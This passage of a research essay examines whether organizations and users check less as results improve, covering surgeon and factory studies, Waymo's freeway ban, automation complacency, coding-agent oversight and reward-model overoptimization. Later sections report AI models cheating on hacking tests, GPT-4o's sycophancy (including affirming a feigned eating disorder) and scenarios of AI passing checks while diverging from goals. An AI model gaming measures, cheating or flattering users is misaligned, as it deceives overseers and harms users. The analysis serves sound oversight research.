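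This test would miss slow learning. It looked back over ten transplants at most, and a center's transplants were about nine days apart on average, so it usually covered three months or less. A hospital that spent six months investigating a death and then changed its procedures would appear to have learned nothing. The records also identified only the transplant center, so the test might miss what one surgeon learned from a death if several others worked at the same center.

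Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the launch data, and they caution that other researchers' adjustments may reduce the problem, so the launch finding is in doubt but not refuted. Still, the faulty method produces a result in the same direction from random numbers, which is a good reason not to rely on the finding.

### Surgeons who learned from other people's failures

KC, Staats and Gino (2013) reached almost the opposite conclusion about people's own failures. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, they followed 71 Massachusetts surgeons through 6,516 heart bypass operations over ten years, as the surgeons learned a newer technique of operating without stopping the heart. They counted a patient's death in the hospital as a failure. After adjusting for how ill each patient was, they found that a surgeon's own past successes were associated with fewer later deaths, and the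 surgeon's own past failures with more. Past failures by other surgeons at the same hospital were associated with fewer deaths.

They attribute this to how people explain results. A surgeon may attribute a patient's death to the patient's condition, which leaves nothing to change, but attribute the death of a colleague's patient to the colleague's mistake. If so, people often fail to scrutinize their own failures, even ones as obvious as a death. But the study didn't record what the surgeons thought, so this is an interpretation.

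The same statistical flaw may affect this study, because its equation also includes running totals of both successes and failures. But the flaw should have made surgeons' own failures look helpful and their own successes look harmful, and KC and colleagues found the reverse. The flaw therefore probably didn't produce that result, and it may have hidden part of it. The finding about colleagues' failures is less certain, because it only just passed a loose test of significance and running totals make such tests unreliable.

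More recent work on heart surgeons has produced mixed results. Jisoo Park, who coauthored it, told Carnegie Mellon University that repeated failures can both help and harm a person's learning.

Even if organizations learned nothing from failure, they could still scrutinize it more than success. These studies measure whether results improved, and a hospital could investigate every death thoroughly without getting any better. Weak learning from failure is a bigger problem for the argument that organizations should check failures first, since reviews that change nothing are a poor use of limited attention. Some evidence of unequal treatment also doesn't rely on running totals. For example, economists studying basketball coaches compared narrow wins with narrow losses.

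### Drift without a disaster

Accounts of practical drift usually start from an accident, and skeptics can object that this makes harmless drift look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 factories have drifted from their written procedures, with no effect on safety. Investigators will still find drift at about 80 percent of the factories that have accidents, and they may well blame it. To find out whether drift matters, someone would also have to visit the factories that had no accidents.

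Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, raises the same difficulty about near misses. After a serious accident, people search for earlier near misses and almost always find some. Sandman (2014) suggests asking whether the tank that blew up had more near misses in earlier years than the tanks that didn't. If it had no more than the others, those near misses were no reason to worry about that particular tank. The question is often hard to answer because people don't catalogue near misses that lead to nothing.

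Sandman also suggests why safety managers and workers can disagree about the same near misses. A manager may believe that a fairly constant share of near misses, say one in 50, turns into accidents, so more near misses mean more danger. Workers who don't know that share may have seen 100 near misses and no accident, and they take each one as further evidence that the defenses work. But 100 near misses without an accident rule out only shares above about 3 percent, so the workers' experience is compatible with the manager's one in 50.

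The best reply to this objection is to measure vigilance in organizations that weren't selected because they had disasters. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) did something like this with drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. They developed their theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which invites the hindsight objection, but tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent new warning to its label (University of Texas at Austin, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*).

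After a serious error, companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. They link later errors to the fading of this shift over time, as other activities took over again. Polidoro argues that a company can't give both goals its full attention, so it swings between them.

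The study is useful evidence that caution fades when nothing goes wrong, and it doesn't depend on picking companies that met with disaster. But patents and trials are only rough signs of how carefully companies check for danger. A company that tests unusually heavily after a scare and then returns to normal may have stopped overreacting. The cycle also begins with a failure, so the study shows how long the effect of a failure lasts, which is not quite the same as showing that success makes people careless.

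A study of drug factories comes closer to measuring drift. In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (2012), Anand, Gray and Siemsen used inspection records from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration to follow how well plants around the world kept to their quality routines. They found that adherence tended to decay over time and that inspections halted the decay. Mergers seemed to worsen the decay, while being acquired by another company seemed to stop it. Siemsen concluded that the longer a plant has gone without an inspection, the more likely it is to need one.

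Inspectors in this study were examining plants as part of routine regulation, so hindsight is much less of a problem. The plants also varied considerably in how fast they decayed, which counts against the idea that drift is inevitable. In a commentary published with the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Richard Manning, a consultant, noted that larger firms with several factories tended to have less decay than firms with one. He added that the study could not show how companies could avoid such lapses.

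The inspection records also don't show that success caused the decline. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand says that people inevitably become complacent about following steps. That is plausible, but staff turnover or budget cuts could produce the same decline. A stronger test would compare plants that had gone equally long without an inspection, some after a good result and some after a bad one.

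A departure from procedure may also do less harm than it appears. Anand and other researchers later examined the common assumption that poor inspection results lead to drug shortages. Gies College of Business (2025) reported that plants with bad results went on to have fewer shortages. Perhaps the bad results prompted plants to fix their problems, or perhaps the faults inspectors record don't reliably predict which plants will stop producing.

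George Ball and colleagues studied repeat FDA inspections of medical device plants by the same investigator. According to Medical Xpress (2017), they estimated that never sending an investigator back to the same plant could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or roughly 20 percent, for an extra $800,000 in travel costs. This suggests that scrutiny weakens with familiarity. But familiarity may matter more here than success, because an investigator who knows a plant's managers might go easier on them even if the plant had a poor record.

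Together, the studies of drug and device makers are evidence against the claim that drift exists only in hindsight. Routines slip and caution fades even in organizations that researchers did not select for having had an accident. It is still uncertain how much of this comes from good results and how much of it is dangerous.

### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

The skeptics can also point to a recent case in which very good reported safety results did not lead to leniency. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million miles of its driving through June 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

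The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

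This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the pattern, in which good results always put regulators at ease. The department could have pointed to the good crash record and waited, but it treated incidents that hurt nobody as warnings, which people in the near-miss experiments mostly failed to do.

It also had good reason not to be satisfied with the average, which a serious weakness in an uncommon situation would hardly affect. Suppose one mile in a thousand takes a car past freeway construction, and Waymo's injury-crash rate on those miles is ten times the human rate. If its rate on all other miles were about 83 percent below the human rate, its overall rate would still be 82 percent below.

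But the department acted after cars had visibly gone where they shouldn't, in front of road workers, police and other drivers. It did not discover the problem by examining trips that had gone well. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that Waymo itself had already suspended freeway service in May to work on how its cars handled construction zones. According to the department, the incursions kept recurring despite corrective measures.

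Regulators had also been allowing the company to do more. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan, letting it expand into more of Northern and Southern California and use a new vehicle type. The commission had been considering the request since January, so it did not approve the expansion without scrutiny, and its approval doesn't show that the crash record had made anyone less careful. But the sequence fits a regulator that allows more while results are good and pulls back when something visibly goes wrong.

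The ban refutes the claim that a good average protects a company from scrutiny, but it fits the narrower claim that visible failures trigger scrutiny. It is also only one case, and the public heard about it because the regulator acted. If an agency chose not to investigate a company because its numbers were good, there would be no order to report.

A better test would be to see what regulators do when no incident has forced them to act. The Department of Motor Vehicles could, for instance, check how the cars behaved near work zones in a random sample of uneventful freeway trips. If it looks only after a video of a mistake has spread, it will count a trip as safe when a car makes the same mistake on an empty road.

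## Whether people check AI less as it performs better

California's regulator acted on mistakes that other drivers and the police could see. When an AI system writes code or assesses job applicants, the user may be the only person who can notice a mistake, and may have to look hard to find it. Users may check less as the system gets better.

It would be reasonable for people to check an AI somewhat less as it performs better, as they would with a team that has a long clean record. Checking less is a problem if people do it out of habit, or if they check much less than the improvement justifies. Experiments can help tell reasonable reductions from problematic ones because the experimenter decides how often the machine fails.

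### Complacency in the cockpit

Psychologists first studied this in aviation, where they called it automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less after seeing it work reliably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, participants kept a target centered with a joystick and managed fuel levels while an automated system monitored the gauges.

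*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults occurred at unpredictable times. Normally a red warning came on and the automation fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. After that the program reset the gauge, so people could easily miss a fault and never know.

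For some participants, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for others it caught nine. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating system were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. Those with a steady system caught far fewer, and the gap was clear from the second block onward. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a steady system improved but still didn't catch up.

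Participants seem to have relaxed because the machine was predictable, not because it performed well. They were no more alert with a steady machine that missed seven of every 16 faults than with one that missed two. But later experiments with aircraft displays found that realistic levels of reliability, at which failures are rare, severely impaired people's monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. So performance probably does matter once a machine is good enough that it rarely fails.

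The complacency took about 20 minutes to develop, and it developed only when people had other things to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. People with three tasks had moved their attention to the joystick and the fuel, where their instructions had told them to focus. This fits the economists' view of attention as a limited resource, although the participants had no good way of knowing how much they were missing.

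### Recruiters with better and worse advice

A more direct test is to give people AI of different quality and see how carefully they check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

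Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and their instructions included its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The main results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below are estimates adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

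| Advice | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| AI right over 99% of the time | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters clearly followed the AI's advice more often when it was better. Those with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75 percent AI spent ten seconds longer. Dell'Acqua concluded that people stop paying attention when an AI is too good, but these times suggest that the weaker AI made recruiters more careful, rather than the stronger one making them careless.

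There is little evidence that this extra care improved decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75 and 85 percent groups could easily be chance. The group with the weaker AI also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined correctness with recruiters' ratings of their own confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also points out that the instructions differed in tone as well as in numbers. They said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes," and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes," so recruiters may have been responding to the wording.

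Collins's more basic objection is that the recruiters would have done better on this task by checking less. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed the better AI's recommendations, but they overrode them often enough to bring that down to 74 percent. More checking helps only if the checker can tell good advice from bad, and these recruiters had little to go on.

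Even the recruiters whose AI was almost always right ignored it about 15 percent of the time. This is closer to algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm that would do better than a person. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People who had watched the algorithm perform were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. In 2018, the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

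A person could show both aversion and complacency toward a machine, since both can come from judging it by the results they notice. They may trust it too little after seeing a mistake and too much when they haven't seen any. If so, the mistakes people can see will affect their trust far more than the ones they can't. Aversion is different from scrutiny, though. A manager who stops using a forecasting program after one bad forecast has not found out what went wrong, or whether its earlier good forecasts were sound.

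### How better advice can lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua also built a model to show how a more accurate AI could make the final decisions worse. In the model, a recruiter sees the AI's signal about a candidate and estimates how likely the candidate is to be good. The recruiter can then accept that estimate or make the effort to find out for certain, which is worthwhile only if the signal leaves enough doubt. A more accurate AI leaves that much doubt less often, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates and misses some of the AI's remaining mistakes.

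If half the candidates are good and the effort of investigating one equals a tenth of the value of a correct decision, the model gives these results.

| AI right on its own | Candidates investigated | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 75 to 85 percent, it makes two-fifths fewer mistakes, but the model predicts that the final decisions get worse because the recruiter investigates so much less. It predicts that they recover when accuracy reaches 95 percent.

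The recruiter has good reason to check less. Moving from the 75 percent AI to the 85 percent one saves about 31 investigations per 100 candidates and adds about 0.6 mistakes. If avoiding one mistake is worth ten investigations, the saved effort is worth about five times as much as the lost accuracy. An employer might disagree, because a bad hire usually hurts the company much more than it hurts the recruiter. This incentive problem would remain even if the recruiter understood the AI perfectly.

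The model also assumes that investigating always reveals the truth. Under that assumption, people who underestimate the AI never make worse decisions and sometimes make better ones, because they investigate more. The real recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time on their own, so when they distrusted the best AI, they made more mistakes.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

Dell'Acqua told recruiters how often the AI was right. People who use coding agents usually have to judge this from what they see, and flawed code can look fine. After interviewing people about everyday AI use, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on this problem. In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent.

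The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, visibly faulty code for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The order varied between participants. The visibly faulty code failed the built-in tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. The code with a silent defect passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants had to get a passing result before moving on, but had been warned in their instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

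In one task, for example, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the sample data wouldn't reveal this, but testing one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was slightly higher when they were right.

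In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. In 23 of these, the checking was too general to help much, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In 40 cases they checked something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They didn't realize what the evidence meant in five of the 35, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Participants fixed 26 defects through targeted checks and two more in other ways.

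Many of these participants tried to find out whether the code was right but looked in the wrong place, which complicates the idea that people who trust AI stop checking it. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although some of that time must have gone into the repair.

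Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost one point higher out of five on the task where they fixed the defect. A programmer may therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than by asking "Am I sure this is right?"

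### Whether a visible failure makes people more alert

The order of the tasks let Dissanayake and colleagues test whether people become more careful after seeing the agent fail. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50 percent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9 percent). On its face, a single success seems to have been enough to make people less careful again.

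This finding is weak evidence because the 11 cases came from just six people and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the silent defect 75 percent of the time in the refund task, but only 8 percent of the time in a task about merging overlapping class times. The difference between the two sequences remained significant after an adjustment for difficulty, but no adjustment can do much with so few cases.

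Visible failures also made almost no difference overall. Participants fixed 38.9 percent of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after one. This makes the 9 percent figure hard to explain. If a failure made people alert and the alertness then wore off, they should go back to fixing about 39 percent of defects, not fall far below that. The 50 percent figure is only modestly above 39 percent, so most of the gap comes from an unusually poor result among six people. Chance or harder tasks may explain much of it.

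A larger change occurred between the two rounds. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had really performed. One participant, who had expected all three to be right, said that learning one had failed led to more thorough checking. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and no comparison group went without the results. But the improvement is a hint that learning the truth about work that had seemed fine may help people more than seeing an obvious failure does. Participants' average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

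The experiment doesn't show what happens as an agent improves, because every participant used an agent that got four of six tasks wrong. Agents in ordinary use do much better on such short tasks. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row might check even less than these participants did. The stakes were also low, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because of that.

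### What experienced users do

The best evidence of how people behave in real work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on a large number of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

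Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so the change in approvals doesn't by itself show that people check less as they gain experience. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns (stretches of work between Claude's starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

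That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't prove that people are watching more closely. A user who approves each step can reject a bad one instead of interrupting, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop the same mistake. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the user's attention stayed the same or fell somewhat. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with scrutiny. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

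Experienced users may also take on harder work, which would need more corrections. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to test, and that this kind of oversight might develop more slowly in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

These comparisons are about users' experience, not the system's performance. The longest uninterrupted turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when a new model came out. People seem to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it and find bigger jobs for it, not just because the model has improved.

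Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Even perfectly attentive people would have stepped in less often, because there was less to correct. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a flaw that both the employee and Claude missed would have counted as a success.

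### How much an approval is worth

Whether experienced users have given up anything valuable depends on how well people check each step when asked to approve it. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automated safety check and published evidence that people had been checking poorly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presented.

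Whether people stop dangerous requests is a better test of their checking than a 97 percent approval rate, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and during each session a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

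The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits automation complacency, in which each harmless request makes the next seem less worth reading, but tiredness or boredom would produce the same pattern. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and poor human performance helped its case. Even so, a refusal rate this low suggests that users who turn off the requests give up little protection. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people still exercise judgment when they have a real decision to make.

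Mitchell and colleagues agree that clicking through requests is poor oversight, and call the result approval fatigue. But they are less optimistic about having people step in only when something looks wrong. That requires people to recognize problems, and the paper argues that this ability declines as they hand over more of the work. It draws on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare moments when they have to intervene.

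If they are right, a user could move to lighter supervision for good reasons and later be unable to move back. Their evidence comes partly from developers' own accounts and from early studies of AI use, and it is not yet strong for coding agents. In the programming experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. The experiment compared different people at one time, so it can't rule out a decline in skill. For example, skilled programmers might have started using agents earlier and then lost some of their skill, and the two effects would cancel out.

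The disagreement affects what a company should require. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this adds delay without necessarily adding safety. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at carefully chosen points to make people think. These positions are compatible if the pauses are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

### From one user to an organization

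These studies measured people working alone, and an organization could do better or worse. For instance, it could make monitoring somebody's only job, since complacency disappeared in the cockpit experiments when people had no other task. But paying someone only to watch an agent is expensive, and those experiments ran in half-hour sessions, not over months.

Adding a second person may not help catch automation errors. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

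Managers also see less than the user does. They may know that an employee reviewed the agent's code and that it passed its tests, but not what the employee looked for. In the programming experiment, participants relied on the required tests alone in six cases and did only general checking in 23 more. A company's records would show passing tests in all 29 cases, and probably a completed review in most. An organization that counts reviews could therefore think scrutiny was steady while it was becoming less useful.

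An organization has the clear advantage of seeing more failures than any of its members. Suppose 100 employees each give an agent ten tasks a day, and the agent fails visibly once in every 1,000 tasks. Each employee will see a failure about once every 100 working days, which is rare enough to forget, but the company will have one every day. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, an employee might go four years without seeing a failure, while the company would still have one every two weeks.

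The company benefits only if employees report what they see, and the nurses Tucker and Edmondson watched rarely did. A programmer whose agent fails can ask it to try again and have working code a minute later, so the programmer has even less reason to mention the failure.

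## Whether better AI results hide growing divergence

If an agent's visible failures fall from one a day to one every two weeks, it may be doing better work, or it may have become better at passing the company's checks. The failure count would be the same either way. People who worry about AI expect scores to rise faster than the quality they are meant to measure, and checking to weaken as that happens.

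### Societies that get what they measure

In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, starts by comparing two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants has no quick result to learn from. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to help most with goals that are easy to measure over short periods.

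Christiano's scenario doesn't require anyone to want a bad outcome. A police force trying to reduce complaints might start by policing better, then find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints also works. Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and respond with better proxies and new restrictions. His argument depends on these repairs eventually failing because the system has become too complex for people to fix by reasoning about it. They would then have to find repairs by trial and error too, which means using another easily measured goal.

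Christiano also suggests that warnings might not come, because if people fix small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he added that videos of the AI systems' behavior might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that the real problem might involve facts beyond human comprehension. If so, having people check more successes wouldn't be enough.

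Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that this halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the ability to make repairs would soon lose control almost entirely. Christiano accepted that the period might look brief from outside. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

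*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a related process that doesn't require anyone to exploit a measure. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A state that relies on taxes from workers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, even while the economy grows.

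Some argue that existing trends and incentives could gradually erode human influence without a sudden leap in AI or any hostile system. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, observes that such scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Researchers can't run an experiment to test a forecast about a whole civilization, but they can test whether optimizing a proxy makes it diverge from the goal it stands for.

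### How a higher score can mean worse work

The mildest form of divergence between scores and true quality comes from luck. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring results will tend to be both good and lucky. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. True quality then accounts for an expected share V / (V + E) of a score's advantage over the average, where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error.

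If the two variances are equal, a result that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better in quality, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. The gap between score and quality doubles, but quality still improves, so choosing the highest score remains a good policy.

Gao and colleagues also measured a worse form of divergence, in which quality eventually falls. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between the two answers in each of 100,000 pairs, then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family to score well on the proxies.

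In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated adjustments to the language model make high-scoring answers more likely. With both optimization methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score (the large reward model's) rose and then fell.

The fitted formula for best-of-n sampling is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

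and the one for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

R is the true score, measured from a starting value of zero, and ln is the natural logarithm. The distance d measures how far optimization has moved the system from its original behavior. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α reflects how much optimization raises the true score, and β how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both differ between the two formulas and can change with the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

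In best-of-n sampling, the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so anyone who knows n can calculate d. The true score peaks when d reaches α/(2β). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The average proxy score would rise on every line, because the top score among 60,000 answers will usually be higher than the top score among 1,000. A developer who saw only that score couldn't tell that the selected answers had been getting worse once there were more than about 147 to choose from.

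Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Larger proxies and more preference data gave better true scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was nearly the same. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment, though a comparison of two sizes can only hint at a general pattern.

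Penalizing the language model for moving too far from its original behavior had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

Later researchers broadened the result but made its exact form less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, so the problem persists without a separate reward model. However, a quadratic curve in d, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The study also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer.

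*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the amount of preference data matters. It defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher proxy score strictly lowers the true score. Under that definition, the proxy score can diverge widely from the true score while the system is still improving.

All these curves describe optimization against a fixed proxy. In practice, developers stop training, collect new data and replace proxies that have stopped working. Christiano expects this kind of repair to succeed for a while.

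### When failures are the wrong place to look

Checking failures first works badly when flawed work fails less often than sound work, as with the inflated sales reports, and optimization can cause this. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are gamed, meaning they are designed to pass the measure without achieving the goal. At first, 20 percent of the gamed results fail, compared with 5 percent of the 900 sound ones. Of the 65 failures, 20 (31 percent) are gamed, so checking failures is a good way to find gamed results.

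Developers then train the system to fail less often. This discourages the tricks that get caught and reinforces the ones that pass, until only 1 percent of gamed results fail.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Only 1 of the 46 failures (2 percent) is now gamed, compared with 99 of the 954 successes (10 percent). Reviewing all 46 failures would uncover one gamed result, while reviewing 46 randomly chosen results would uncover between four and five on average.

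There is exactly as much gaming as before, but a manager who read the investigations could reasonably report that it had almost disappeared. Failures have dropped from 65 to 46, and reviewers trace 45 of the 46 to ordinary mistakes in honest work.

A cybersecurity test gives a rough idea of whether this happens in practice. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 AI models attempted 23 hacking tasks and researchers audited the record of each attempt. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The honest pass rate was 26.1 percent.

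Kouremetis also gives a baseline cheating rate of 33 percent. If that is the share of all attempts that involved cheating, those attempts failed about 53 percent of the time and the honest ones about 61 percent. Cheating would then have occurred in about 30 percent of failures and 37 percent of passes. An auditor looking for cheating would have found slightly less of it by starting with the failures than by choosing attempts at random. The reversal still appears here, but it is much smaller than in the table because many attempts to cheat didn't work.

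### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

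According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI was training partly on a proxy that users supplied, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, reproduces its first explanation. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A kind of answer that pleases someone today may be bad for them if they get it every day for a month.

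The programmer Willison (2025) found the first explanation thin and compared the more detailed second one to a good report on a technical outage. In the second explanation, OpenAI said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company thought that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

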